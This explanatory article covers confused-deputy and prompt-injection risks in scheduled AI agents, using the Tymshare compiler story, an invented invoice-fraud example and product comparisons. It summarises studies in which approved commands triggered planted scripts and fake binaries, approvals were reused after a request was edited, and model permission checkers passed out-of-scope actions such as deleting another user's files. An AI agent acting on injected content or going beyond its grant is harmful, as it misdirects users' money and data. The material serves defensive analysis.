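# Confused-deputy attacks on scheduled AI agents: when consent to one action is used for another

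## What is a confused deputy, and how can a scheduler turn an agent into one?

A confused deputy is a program that someone leads into using its authority, such as the right to write to a file or spend from a bank account, for a purpose that authority does not cover. A deputy is any program that acts for others, using either authority they gave it or its own. The attacker can make an ordinary-looking request, without stealing a password or breaking into anything, and the deputy carries it out with authority the attacker lacks. The name comes from a 1988 article about a compiler. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) described such problems as a common class of security incident in many systems, including the web.

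AI agents are deputies too. An agent here is a program built around a large language model that chooses and carries out actions, such as reading mail or making a payment, to pursue a goal that a person has stated in ordinary language. Several companies now offer agents with a scheduler, so a person can set up a job once and have the agent do it every morning or every week. The person consents at scheduling time, when they set up the job. The agent chooses its exact actions at firing time, when the scheduler starts the job, often based on material that strangers can write, so consent to one action can end up being used for another.

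### The compiler at Tymshare

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy told what he called "a nearly true story", with inessential details changed. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that turns a programmer's code into code a machine can run. The compiler was in a system directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file where it would write optional debugging output.

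Tymshare's engineers wanted to know which features of the programming language people used, so they made the compiler collect statistics in a file called STAT, which was also in SYSX. To let the compiler write there, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to any file in its own directory. The compiler only needed to write to STAT, but it could now write to every other file in SYSX too, including BILL, which held the company's billing information.

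A customer learned the name of that file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system checked that the compiler's licence allowed this and opened the file. The debugging output overwrote the billing records, and Tymshare lost them.

Every access check had passed. The customer was allowed to run the compiler and name an output file, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. Miller and colleagues argue that the fault was in using a right the compiler properly held for a purpose the right was not meant to serve. In their simplified version, the compiler has access to BILL because it writes the bills itself. In Hardy's original, it has access to BILL only because its licence is broader than it needs. Limiting that licence to STAT would have protected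 the billing records, but a customer could still have named STAT as the debugging file and ruined the statistics. Hardy points out that any solution must protect STAT as well.

Hardy's diagnosis is that the compiler ran with authority from two sources. It had the rights of whoever started it while it ran, and its licence also let it write in SYSX. It was supposed to use the licence for the statistics and the customer's rights for the debugging output. In Hardy's phrase it served "two masters", and it could not tell the operating system which one a given request was for. The request consisted of a file name, and the operating system allowed it if either source of authority was sufficient.

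Hardy considers several ways the compiler could have checked the file name first. It could have refused names in other directories, but people had good reasons to send output there. It could have refused names in SYSX, but the output code was older than that name, and someone with legitimate access to the directory might well want output there. Banning the name BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to change the compiler whenever another was added. These checks all rely on the file name, which identifies a file but not whose right should be used to open it. A request for the same file can be proper from an administrator and improper from a customer.

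Hardy also describes how correct code can become wrong over time, which matters more for schedulers than it did for compilers. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and it became wrong without being changed when the engineers later added the licence. To notice this, they would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

Tymshare first tried to fix the problem with a system call that let a program "switch hats", choosing between its own authority and its invoker's before it opened a file. With the invoker's hat on, the request to open BILL correctly fails. But some applications soon turned out to need more than two hats, and programs could have authority over other things besides files. Meanwhile, the rules for opening a file had grown until Hardy needed fourteen "ands" and "ors" to write them down. He came to prefer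 capabilities, which are unforgeable references that both name an object and carry the right to use it.

Later writers have tried to pin the idea down formally. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions on a user $U$, a deputy $D$ and a right $r$ over an object $o$:

1. $U$ does not have the right: $(o,r) \notin Priv(U)$.
2. $D$ has it: $(o,r) \in Priv(D)$.
3. $U$ sends $D$ a request.
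4. As a consequence of the request, $D$ exercises the right.

Hardy's case meets all four conditions, with BILL as the object and writing as the right. The compiler's normal operation meets them too. A customer has no right to write to STAT but the compiler does, and when the customer asks it to compile a program, it writes to STAT as Tymshare intended. Deputies exist largely to do things for people that those people may not do directly, so a mismatch of rights isn't enough to make a deputy confused. The four conditions leave out purpose, which is also the hardest thing to write into a rule.

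### The same terms, applied to agents

An agent acts through tools, which are functions that the surrounding software runs at the model's request, such as sending an email, searching a database or paying a bill. The model produces a structured request, the host program executes it, and the result comes back to the model as text. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, focus on the moment of this request because that is when a plan affects the outside world.

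A principal is the person, organisation or program on whose behalf an action takes place. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), used the word for any entity in a system that receives authorisations, and called it "the unit of accountability". Hardy's compiler had two principals, the customer and Tymshare. An agent commonly has at least two, because the user sets its task and the company that deploys it sets limits. Someone does not become a principal just by emailing the user.

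Designation means specifying an object or action. The name of the billing file was a designation, and so is a bank account number on a payment order. Ambient authority is authority that applies to whatever a program does, without the program selecting which permission to use. Miller and colleagues compare it to a building without keys, where each door opens or stays shut depending on who is in front of it. Their technical example is the usual way of opening a file in Unix, where the program supplies a file name but no credential, and the request succeeds or fails. An agent that stays logged in to a bank works in a similar way. Its payment request contains an account number and an amount, and the login covers any values the agent enters. Miller and colleagues warn that when designations and authority travel through a system separately, recombining them is likely to produce confused deputies.

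A grant is the stored record of a consent, which the system later checks to decide whether an action may run. In *Approval Laundering*, a study of coding agents, Wang (2026) distinguishes the grant from the particular call it later allows. The distinction is needed because a person can approve a pattern, such as every command that begins with "npm run test", before any such command exists. A grant that covers a class of future actions is a standing rule. Scheduled jobs push people towards standing rules. In *Schedule tasks*, the guide to its own scheduler, Mistral advises users to set the relevant actions to "Always allow" in advance if a job must send or change something while nobody is at the screen. Mistral also suggests limiting unattended jobs to reading and summarising.

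Prompt injection means placing text in material that an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it. He explains that this works because a language model predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, with no built-in boundary between instructions and the material to work on. He therefore calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy" and thinks that designers can reduce the risk but not remove it. Concern about email is almost as old as AI assistants. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes a stranger's email that tells someone's assistant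 to delete all of that person's messages.

A time-of-check to time-of-use flaw occurs when a program checks something, the thing changes, and the program goes on as if the check still held. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied this flaw in agents that validate a file or a reply from another service and use it afterwards. An attacker who swaps a configuration file between the check and the use can get the agent to use a file it never checked. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that a web page can likewise change between an agent's plan and its click.

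An agent is a less predictable deputy than Hardy's compiler. The compiler followed fixed code, while an agent's next step depends on the text it reads and can differ from one run to the next. Surapani and colleagues add that the authority now passes through several parties, including the user, the operator, the agent, any helper agents and the outside services. Tymshare's customer had to type a file name into a command, but someone who wants to misdirect an agent can put the harmful request in a document or an email and wait for the agent to read it.

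### An invoice on a Monday morning

In an invented example, a user sets up a job on Monday 1 June for an agent to read the inbox every Monday at 08:00 and pay approved suppliers' invoices up to 500 euros. The agent can read the user's mail and make payments from the user's bank account. Because nobody will be watching when the job runs, the user allows payments in advance.

Before the job runs on Monday 15 June, a stranger sends an email saying that one of the approved suppliers has changed banks and giving a new account number. The scheduler starts the job at 08:00. The agent reads the mail, finds an invoice from that supplier for 420 euros, and pays it into the new account.

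As at Tymshare, the obvious checks all pass. The supplier is on the approved list, the amount is under the limit, the job ran on the scheduled day, and the agent presented a valid login to the bank. The authority to pay came from the user on 1 June, but the designation, in this case the account number, came from a stranger on 15 June. The stranger had no power to move the user's money, and the user had never seen the account number. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the compiler story, where the compiler used one party's authority to open a resource that another party had designated.

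The scheduler puts two weeks between the two halves and removes the person from the second. If the user had been at the screen, a request to confirm a payment of 420 euros to an unfamiliar account might have prompted them to call the supplier, though plenty of people would have clicked through it. Whether the user gets a chance to review the payment depends on the product and its settings. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a task that reaches an action requiring approval pauses until the user has reviewed it. Anthropic's *Automate work with routines* describes scheduled sessions of its coding agent that run without approval prompts and whose actions in connected services appear under the user's name. In that case, a supplier or colleague who later looked at the record would see an action apparently taken by the user.

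This is plain fraud, and a human bookkeeper could fall for the same email. The email only has to make a false statement of fact, because the order to pay has been in place since 1 June. A filter that searches incoming mail for suspicious commands may therefore find none. *AIRGuard* (2026) uses the term "authority confusion" for agents that take content under an attacker's influence as sufficient reason to act, and points out that a well-formed email address found in a document may still belong to an unauthorised recipient. Similarly, the new account number is valid and was in the inbox, but neither fact is a reason to send money to it.

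Some current definitions would exclude this case. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) reserves the term confused deputy for an agent that uses its own wider permissions to serve a logged-in user who lacks them. In its example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent can read the personnel database and the employee can't. That agent could have avoided the error by acting with the employee's permissions. The same rule doesn't help on 15 June, because the logged-in user is allowed to pay the supplier and the agent is using that permission. The person who wrote the email lacks the permission but never logged in.

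Checking the action against the task does not obviously help either, because on 15 June the user asked for payments and the agent made one. Surapani and colleagues trace a path that also involves an inbox full of invoices, but there the user has asked only for a summary. Because the agent hands the work to a finance helper without passing on the read-only limit, text in one message leads to a payment. Anyone who compares that user's request with what happened can see the deviation.

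The user named a task, a class of payees and a ceiling, which is more careful than the open-ended prompts OpenAI warns users of its ChatGPT agent against, such as "Check my email and handle everything". But the instruction didn't specify which accounts the agent could pay. Perhaps the user agreed only to payments into the accounts the suppliers had on 1 June. Enforcing that limit would have prevented the theft, but it would also block payment to an honest supplier who has changed banks, much as a ban on names in SYSX would have stopped people who were entitled to write there. Or perhaps, by telling the agent to read the inbox and pay what it found, the user agreed to whatever account details the inbox supplied. In that case the agent stayed within its instructions, and the fault lies in a standing rule that was too broad from the start.

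Most users, if asked, would probably give a third answer. They would say they agreed to an effect, which is that the supplier gets its money and the debt is settled. By that standard, the payment of 15 June was clearly outside the consent. That standard is also the hardest to apply at 08:00 on a Monday, because the payment order doesn't show who owns the account.

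## What happens between scheduling an agent's job and running it?

Until it runs, a scheduled job exists only as a saved record containing some text, a trigger and links to accounts. The record doesn't list the agent's actions, because the agent hasn't chosen them yet.

For example, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can schedule it to run on the company's servers while their own computers are off. Anthropic launched this feature in April 2026 as "routines" and now calls it "scheduled tasks". Anthropic suggests using it to tidy a software team's issue tracker, where people report bugs and request features, every weeknight. Claude reads the issues filed since the last run, labels them, assigns each one to a person based on the code it concerns, and posts a summary to the team's Slack.

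### Setting up the job and waiting for the trigger

To set up the job, someone on the team writes the prompt, picks a schedule, selects the repository (the project's store of code) and reviews the connectors, which link Claude to services such as Slack. These choices fix the job's wording, the services it can reach and when it starts, but not which issues Claude will find, who will get them or what the summary will say.

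Some companies encourage people to schedule a prompt they have already seen work. When Google added scheduled actions to its Gemini app, Citron (2025), a product director there, suggested turning a prompt already in use into a recurring one. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. Its developers recommend in *How automations work* that the agent itself offer a schedule when a user keeps asking for the same thing. The agent restates the job in plain words, and once the user confirms, it creates the job and runs it immediately as a test. The developers promise that "what you approve is exactly what the schedule will produce". The test shows the user what the output looks like and where it goes, but next week's run will read different messages, so the user has approved the job based on only one example.

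The system saves the prompt, the trigger and a record of which accounts the job may use. In Claude Code, if the user's connection to GitHub, a code-hosting service, has expired when a run is due, the task skips that run. It turns off after 72 hours without a connection. Other details stay fixed with little notice to the user. A Gemini action that depends on location keeps using the place where the user created it, according to Google's help page *Schedule actions in Gemini Apps*. Someone who schedules a weather report and then moves to another city will get the old city's weather until they edit the job.

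Users decide when a clock-triggered job runs, but for an event-triggered job they choose the kind of event, and somebody else often causes it. ChatGPT tasks can start when a Gmail message arrives, someone posts in a Slack channel, or there is activity on a pull request (a proposed code change). OpenAI allows each user up to 30 event-triggered runs an hour and 720 a day across all tasks. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* describes a similar email trigger in Spark, a newer feature separate from scheduled actions.

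An event can also bring text with it. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents, a trigger sends the agent a message called a payload. The payload combines information about the event with instructions for handling it, according to Microsoft's *Event trigger overview*. The agent's builder writes the instructions, but an outsider may have written the event information, for instance when the event is an incoming email.

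In May 2026, when another program started a Claude Code job and sent text with it, Anthropic added that text to the prompt as a user's message. By 12 November, Anthropic was labelling the text as untrusted and warning Claude to ignore any instructions in it unless the saved prompt allowed for them. This exception covers many useful jobs. For example, a job that investigates alerts has to use the alert it receives, and Anthropic advises users to write a prompt that explicitly refers to the incoming text.

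When the trigger fires, the scheduler opens a session and loads the prompt and other material. Claude Code normally starts a new session with a fresh copy of the repository, including any skills (reusable instructions) saved in it. If a pull request in the task's first repository started the run, Claude begins from the proposed code, so whoever proposed the change wrote part of what the agent reads. Other schedulers can carry over more from earlier runs. ChatGPT's monitoring tasks can use information from previous runs, and an OpenClaw job can either start clean or continue a session that keeps its history. Levi (2026), in *Scheduled Agents Are Unattended Agents*, warns that a note the agent wrote during one compromised run can steer many later ones.

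### A stored script and a stored prompt

A scheduled agent differs from an ordinary scheduled script in how it decides what to do when it runs. A script that backs up a folder every night runs the same commands on whatever files are there. It may behave differently when the disk is full, but only because its author wrote instructions for a full disk. Data can sometimes make a badly written script do something its author never intended, but programmers treat that as a bug.

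A stored prompt has no such list of cases. Each night, the model reads the prompt again with that night's issues and works out a new series of tool calls. If an issue mentions a second repository or asks for an urgent reply, the model has to judge whether acting on that is part of the job. A different model may also interpret the same prompt, because a job can list fallback models to use when its main one fails, according to OpenClaw's *Automation payloads*.

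OpenClaw can schedule both prompts for a model and scripts, and its rules for converting a prompt into a script show how much the two differ. OpenClaw's *Manage automations* gives the example of a prompt that tells the agent to read a disk-usage figure, raise an alert if it is 85 or higher, and otherwise stay silent. OpenClaw offers to replace such a prompt with a script only if the whole decision is one comparison against one number. Every run it compares must have used the same command, and the history must include both an alert and a quiet run, followed by at least four more runs that agree with the rule. If the prompt contains an exception or wording that OpenClaw doesn't recognise, the job stays with the model. The new script repeats the command from those runs and can use only the tool that runs commands.

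Those conditions are strict, even though the job is about the simplest anyone would schedule. The issue-tracker job would fail them, because choosing the right person for a bug isn't a comparison against a number. That is also why it makes sense to use an agent, which can handle an issue nobody anticipated. But the user can't work out what a run will do by reading their own prompt, whereas a programmer can usually work out what a script will do by reading it with some effort.

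Copilot Studio is in between. The maker defines the actions beforehand, and the agent can only choose from them. The maker can also set an action's input in advance if it never changes, but otherwise the model fills it in. Limiting the actions helps less when the danger is in an input, as with the account number in the invoice example.

A product change can also replace a firm limit with an instruction. In May 2026, Claude Code could send changes only to branches (separate lines of work in a repository) whose names began with "claude/", unless the user changed a setting. By November, Claude still used such branches, but the saved prompt could direct it elsewhere, and Anthropic pointed users to GitHub's branch rules for controlling where a run could write.

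When the model requests an action, the outside service receives valid credentials and carries it out. Slack can check whether the user's account may post in a channel, but it can't check whether the message matches the prompt, because it never receives the prompt. Claude Code marks the run as succeeded if the session ended without reporting a failure. Anthropic warns that this label doesn't mean Claude did what the prompt described, and that users have to read the transcript to find out.

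| Part of the job | Settled at scheduling time | Settled at firing time |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The wording of the saved prompt | How the model interprets it, and the contents of any file it refers to |
| Accounts and tools | Which ones the job may use | Whether the logins still work, and which ones the model uses |
| Start | The clock time or the kind of event | The particular event and any text that comes with it |
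| Reading material | Where to look, such as an inbox or a repository | The messages, files and notes that are there |
| Actions | Limits on tools, and any inputs set in advance | The tool calls, their order and their remaining inputs |
| Approval | Standing rules and approval settings | Whether an action needs an answer, and whether anyone gives one |
| Effect | The result the user wants | What the outside services actually change |

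### How five products compare

The next table is based on the makers' documentation as of 12 November 2026 for Claude Code, 20 October for ChatGPT, 1 May for Gemini, and late November and early December for OpenClaw. Microsoft's entry is based on its 2026 documentation.

| Product | Whose identity a run uses | What it can use by default | Can a run stop to ask? | Who can edit the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
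| Claude Code scheduled tasks | The user who owns the task | All the user's connectors | Yes, in some cases | The owner |
| ChatGPT scheduled tasks | The user, through their connected apps | Supported apps the user has connected, within the permissions granted | Yes, the task pauses | The owner |
| Gemini scheduled actions | The user, through their connected apps | Apps the user has connected | Google does not specify | The user, in the chat or in settings |
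| Copilot Studio triggers | The maker | The actions and logins the maker has set up | No, an unattended run must need no user input | The maker |
| OpenClaw cron jobs | The job's owner, though command and script jobs have the host program's privileges | Every tool, if an operator creates the job without setting limits | Off by default for commands on the host machine | The owner, the creator or an administrator |

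Copilot Studio differs most from the others in whose credentials the agent uses. A maker can publish an agent for colleagues to use, but its triggers run only on the maker's credentials. For the agent to run unattended, every action that needs a login must also use the maker's credentials. According to Microsoft's *Add an event trigger*, makers see a warning before publishing that the agent may let users reach data they shouldn't have access to. Tymshare's customers could similarly use the compiler's licence to change a file they had no permission to change.

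Microsoft has announced alternatives to using the maker's credentials. D365 Hub's *Microsoft Copilot Studio* reproduces a notice promising that, from June 2025, triggers could use each user's own credentials, but according to Microsoft's documentation, triggers can still use only the maker's. In a later notice, reposted by the website itelio, Microsoft planned a setting for 25 August 2026, off by default, that lets administrators block maker-provided credentials in an agent's tools. An organisation that turned it on would presumably have to give up unattended runs that need a login, as long as those runs depend on the maker's credentials.

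A job can also keep running after the person who set it up has left. Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for shared chat channels, runs jobs with the channel's connections, and anyone in the channel can edit those jobs. Anthropic's *Set up routines* explains that the jobs continue if their creator leaves the organisation but stop if someone removes the creator from the channel. OpenClaw is stricter. Deleting a job's owner stops the next run, and when an administrator assigns an active job to someone else, the new owner has to open it and agree to use their own account before it runs with their access.

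The defaults tend to give a job more access than it needs. Claude Code includes every connector, and Claude can use them to write as well as read, so a job that needs only Slack and the issue tracker can also use the owner's other connected services unless the owner removes them. OpenClaw gives an operator's job every tool unless the operator sets limits, but a job created by an agent gets only the tools the agent had when it created the job. In ChatGPT, a user may even have a job they never asked for, since OpenAI notes that connecting a financial account can create a weekly finances update, which the user can pause or delete.

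Levi, writing for a security company, argues that a scheduled job either already has a permission or fails, because nobody is there to approve anything. He adds that when a job fails at two in the morning, people respond by granting the missing permission, and these permissions accumulate. This was a fair description of Claude Code in May 2026, when Anthropic told users there would be no approval prompts during a run. By 12 November, new runs normally started in what Anthropic calls auto mode, where a separate model allows or blocks actions that would otherwise wait for approval. A run still stops if an action matches a rule that requires asking, or if the separate model has blocked actions repeatedly. It then waits until someone opens the run and answers, so a job that stops overnight may still be unfinished in the morning. ChatGPT tasks pause in a similar way, so Levi's two outcomes no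 longer cover every case for at least two of the products.

Anthropic also says the saved prompt "can't act as approval or consent" for what happens during the run. Claude carries out the prompt as its assignment, but the trigger proves only that an authorised session on the user's account stored the text earlier. Each step of the job therefore needs permission separate from the order to do it, although in auto mode a model usually gives that permission.

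OpenClaw lets commands run on the host machine without approval by default. If the operator turns approvals on, a scheduled run on the main host waits if someone has an approval app connected, and otherwise OpenClaw denies the command at once, according to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*. A user who chooses "Always allow" lets later runs of the same job repeat that exact command without asking. These approvals cover only commands. In isolated runs, which start with a clean session, OpenClaw tells the model that nobody is present to clarify or approve, so it should finish the job or report a failure instead of ending with a question.

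In most of these products, only the owner can change the job itself. ChatGPT users can share a task, but the recipient gets a separate copy that runs with their own account and apps. Many more people can often access the material a job reads, which can include the job's real instructions. Levi calls an editable source of such instructions "the real prompt". OpenClaw's *Standing orders* recommends keeping detailed instructions in a workspace file and writing a scheduled prompt that tells the agent to follow them. The agent loads the file in every session, so anyone who edits it changes all later runs without changing the schedule or the saved prompt.

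These files can also contain approval rules. In one of OpenClaw's examples, the owner reviews every social media post for the first 30 days, and after that the agent has standing approval to publish. The rule is text for the model to follow, and anyone who can edit the file can remove the 30-day review period.

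## In what ways can the action that runs differ from the one agreed to?

With a standing rule, there is no single approved action to compare with the one that ran. An early draft of Wang's study relied on that comparison, so it failed on standing rules. The September 2026 version instead compares each action with the permission granted. Wang tested no schedulers, but the method suits them because scheduled jobs nearly always run on standing rules.

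### A grant and a later call

Wang writes a grant $G$ and a later call $c$ as two short records:

$$G = (principal,\ agent,\ session,\ tool,\ scope)$$
$$c = (agent,\ session,\ tool,\ arguments)$$

The scope is the pattern the person agreed to, and the arguments are the values the agent fills in later. In the invoice job, $G$ contains the user, the agent and session present on 1 June, the payment tool, and the scope "approved suppliers, up to 500 euros". The call on 15 June has the same agent and tool but a new session. Its arguments are the supplier, 420 euros and the new account number.

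Whether the call falls within the grant is a yes-or-no question, which Wang writes as $D_G(c)$. What the call does depends on more than its wording, so Wang adds $\sigma$, the state of the machine when the call runs, including its scripts and settings. $E(c,\sigma)$ is everything the call then reads or changes, including through other programs it starts. $Perm_G(c)$ is the set of effects that the grant licenses for that call. A mismatch occurs when the system runs $c$ without asking again and

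$$\neg D_G(c) \quad \text{or} \quad E(c,\sigma) \not\subseteq Perm_G(c).$$

A call can fall outside the grant and run anyway, as a payment of 600 euros would if the payment tool ignored the spending ceiling. A call can also match the grant but do something the grant didn't license. For example, a payment of 420 euros to an approved supplier might also sign the user up for a monthly direct debit. Software can catch the 600-euro payment by comparing the call with the grant, but this check would miss the direct debit because nothing in the call mentions one.

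Wang sets out a policy for deciding what a grant covers. If the person approved an exact command, the later command must match it character for character. If they approved a pattern, the command must fit it. The agent and session must also match those in the grant, unless the settings explicitly extend it to others. Without that exception, every scheduled run would fall outside its grant, since each run normally starts a new session. Scheduling a job is presumably the clearest way for a user to extend a grant to later sessions.

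Under Wang's policy on effects, a grant covers what its text names and what the command directly produces. It doesn't cover access to a specific resource that Wang designates in each test if the command reaches that resource through a mechanism the text doesn't mention. For example, a test program may read its usual test files, but not an unrelated file that a script elsewhere in the project makes it read. The person could have read that script, but Wang doesn't assume that anyone did.

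### Six classes, applied to the invoice job

Wang sorts mismatches into six classes. Five correspond to a part of the grant or the call: scope, arguments, session, tool and agent. The sixth is about what the person saw when they agreed.

In a scope mismatch, the call fits the approved pattern, but a program it starts accesses something the pattern doesn't mention. Suppose the payment tool attaches the user's latest bank statement to every payment notice. The supplier gets the 420 euros the user wanted to pay, but also sees the other payments listed on the statement.

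Argument mismatches work in much the same way, as Wang acknowledges, except that the command's own arguments should have limited the effect. The user might approve a payment of exactly 420 euros for one invoice. If the payment service has a setting that settles all of a supplier's open invoices together, it also pays an invoice the user is disputing.

In a session mismatch, a later session uses an approval given in an earlier one. Scheduled jobs do this by design, so the problem is approvals the user gave for something else. For example, while chatting with the agent on 3 June, the user might pay a builder's deposit and click "Always allow" to stop the prompts. If the scheduler uses the same store of approvals, the Monday job can now pay the builder too.

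A tool mismatch can occur when the agent uses a tool the user never approved, or when an approved tool keeps its name but the program behind it changes. For example, an agent that reaches the limit on bank transfers might pay with the user's credit card instead. A tool called "pay" might send bank transfers on 1 June and, after an update, use a service that takes a commission.

A different agent can also run the action. If the main agent hands the payments to a helper agent, the helper uses an approval that the user gave to the main agent. This is often harmless, but the helper may have received a shortened version of the instructions that leaves out the 500-euro ceiling.

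Finally, the setup screen may have misled the user. If it said "Pay approved suppliers" but the system stored a rule allowing payments to anyone, every later payment could follow the rule but not what the user thought they had agreed to. Even an accurate screen can turn consent to one action into consent to many. In an example from Anthropic, Claude Code asks to run "npm test", described as "Run the test suite". One possible answer is to stop asking about "npm test *", where the asterisk stands for whatever might follow. The prompt shows this wider rule, but the person choosing it has only one command in mind.

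### What Wang measured in Claude Code

Wang gave Claude Code ordinary programming tasks, with approvals already in its settings and no planted instructions. For most classes, Wang added something that only an out-of-bounds action would touch, such as a file containing a marker. A run counted as a mismatch if Claude Code let such an action through. The 95% intervals measure how uncertain each rate is after so few runs.

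| Class | What counted as a mismatch | Runs with a mismatch | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | An approved test command started a program that read a file outside the grant | 20 of 20 | 100% | 83.9–100% |
| Arguments | An approved commit command swept in an edit the user had not approved | 9 of 20 | 45% | 25.8–65.8% |
| Session | A new session used a rule that stood for an earlier session's approval | 20 of 20 | 100% | 83.9–100% |
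| Tool (a different tool) | A shell command reached the network when only a web-fetching tool had approval | 0 of 19 | 0% | 0–16.8% |
| Tool (the same name) | An approved command name started a different program, which changed a file | 20 of 20 | 100% | 83.9–100% |
| Delegated agent | A helper agent ran a script that only the main agent had approval to run | 18 of 19 | 94.7% | 75.4–99.1% |
| What the person was shown | The description of a command left out the name of the file it touched | 2 of 20 | 10% | 2.8–30.1% |

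The two tool results show that Claude Code checks the tool and the command text against the approved rules, but not which program the command runs. It refused every attempt to replace the web-fetching tool with a shell command. But a shell finds a program by looking for its name in a list of directories, and Wang put a false version of "cat", a standard command for displaying files, near the front of that list. The command text stayed the same, so it still passed the check. In one run, the model reasoned that it shouldn't use its permission to read as a backdoor for writing and declined to write anything, but the false program had already changed the file.

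Git, the system most programmers use to keep versions of their code, saves work in two steps. A developer stages the changes they want to keep and then commits them. In Wang's test, the approval covered only the command `git commit -m "wip"`, which commits whatever is staged and labels it "wip", for work in progress. The repository also had a pre-commit hook, a script that Git runs before every commit, and this hook staged every changed file. Wang had left an unstaged edit in a file of scratch notes, and in 9 of the 20 runs that edit ended up in the commit.

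In eight of those nine runs the model used the approved command unchanged, and in the ninth it added a harmless status check at the end. In ten other runs the model tried a narrower commit, for example one limited to a single source file, and Claude Code refused it because the text didn't match the approval. The last run attempted no commit. So every commit that Claude Code allowed included the notes, and the 45% mostly reflects how often the model used the approved wording.

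It's debatable whether the developer had agreed to this. Wang says such hooks are common, and a developer who relies on one may want every commit to include everything. A developer who had forgotten the hook and left a password in the notes would feel differently. Wang counts all nine runs as mismatches because the approved text doesn't mention the hook. Wang acknowledges that this is the study's own policy and that the study didn't ask any users what they thought they were approving.

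The session result depends on that policy even more. Anthropic documents that choosing "don't ask again" for a shell command saves the approval permanently for that command and project directory, so a later session that uses the rule behaves as documented. Wang also wrote the rule into the settings before the run and never observed one session granting an approval and another using it. The delegation result depends on a similar choice, since Wang stipulates that approval for the main agent doesn't extend to its helpers. These two results are good evidence that Claude Code applies saved rules regardless of which session or agent is using them, but they don't show that users would object.

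The low figure for what the person was shown has a different problem, which is that Wang's program only checked whether the description named the file, and no people took part in the test. A description can name the file and still mislead, or be clear without naming it.

Wang built the environments to contain these traps, so the rates don't predict how often mismatches occur in ordinary projects. In the scope and same-name tests, the planted script took effect whenever the approved command ran, so a rate of 100% mainly confirms that nothing stopped the command. All the results come from one version of Claude Code with one model, and the 138 runs weren't fully independent because they all loaded extra plug-in instructions and a summary of an earlier session. The scoring originally counted any refusal during a run as a success for Claude Code, even if the mismatch had already happened. Correcting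 this raised the scope result from 16 to 20 out of 20.

Wang tried to repeat the tests on Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, but found no approval step for individual calls in the mode that scripts can use, so there was no approval to compare with the action that ran.

*Loopjacking* (Kumar, 2026) examines a related failure in other products, one that involves an attacker. In the main test, an administrator approves a mock transfer of 20 units to a known vendor. A user who can edit the request but can't approve it then changes it to 2,000 units for a different recipient, and the product carries out the changed transfer under the old approval. The attack worked in Agno AgentOS and, under one arrangement of permissions, in LangGraph Agent Server, both systems for running agents. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, rejected the changed request in all six trials. In an older release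 of OpenClaw, the approval screen showed only part of the command, so nobody needed to change anything after the approval. The next release fixed this.

Kumar chose the products to compare different mechanisms, so the results don't measure how common the failure is. But they show that a product can pause for approval, save the request and resume it later without losing track of what the person approved.

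Instead of matching text, a system can use a model to check whether an action is within the user's request, but this can fail too. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automatic permission checkers of three coding agents. Even when given the users' original requests, the checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond those requests. In one case, a checker approved an agent's proposal to delete another user's files.

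None of this solves the commit problem, where the approved text was fine but its effect was too broad. Wang's proposed defence, a signed token tied to each grant, barely helps with that problem. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a design that comes closer. The command runs first, and then a model receives a report of its effects, including anything the command has set up to happen at a later build or commit. The system keeps the results only if the model approves. This might well have caught the scratch notes, but it would be much less useful for the invoice job, because a bank transfer can't usually be tried out and then discarded.

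### Confused deputy, time-of-check flaw or prompt injection?

These labels matter because each implies a different repair, but they fit the commit example badly. Nobody attacked the developer or tried to borrow the agent's authority, and the model read no planted instructions. The hook was there before and after the approval, so a check for changes would have found nothing. Wang calls the failure a confused deputy, but describes this as an analogy. Wang suggests working out a command's effects before anyone approves it, but the study didn't attempt this.

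Small changes to the invoice job produce cleaner examples of each flaw. Suppose a junior employee who may not pay suppliers asks the company's shared agent to set up the job, and the agent pays with the finance department's login. This is a confused deputy in the strict sense of *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, which writes $R$ for the set of permitted accesses and requires that

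$$(user,\ target) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (agent,\ target) \in R.$$

As with the salary request, the fix is to make the agent act with the employee's permissions. MITRE's *CWE-441*, the confused-deputy entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, similarly advises that a program passing on a request should also pass on the requester's identity, all the way to the target. The bank would then see the junior employee's name on the payment and refuse it.

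Suppose the user has the right to pay. At 08:00 the agent looks up a supplier in the company's list and confirms that the account number is correct. A moment later, a bookkeeper imports a faulty spreadsheet that replaces the number with another firm's. The payment tool then looks up the supplier again by name and pays the wrong firm. Passing on the user's identity wouldn't prevent this, because the user has the right to pay. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, and MITRE's *CWE-367* recommends locking the resource before checking it, or at least shortening the gap between check and use. The simplest fix here is for the agent to give the payment tool the account number it checked.

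Lilienthal and Hong tested a way to shorten that gap for agents. They define the flaw as a change between two successive tool calls, and they judged that 56 of the 66 tasks in their benchmark could contain the flaw. Joining the two calls into one operation cut the average gap from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. That would be useful in the spreadsheet example, but it can't close the two weeks between 1 and 15 June, because the user's consent and the payment can't become one operation when nobody yet knows what the payment will be. There is little other research. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* lists only two papers on this flaw in agents, Lilienthal and Hong's and one that found it to be common in ten open-source browser agents.

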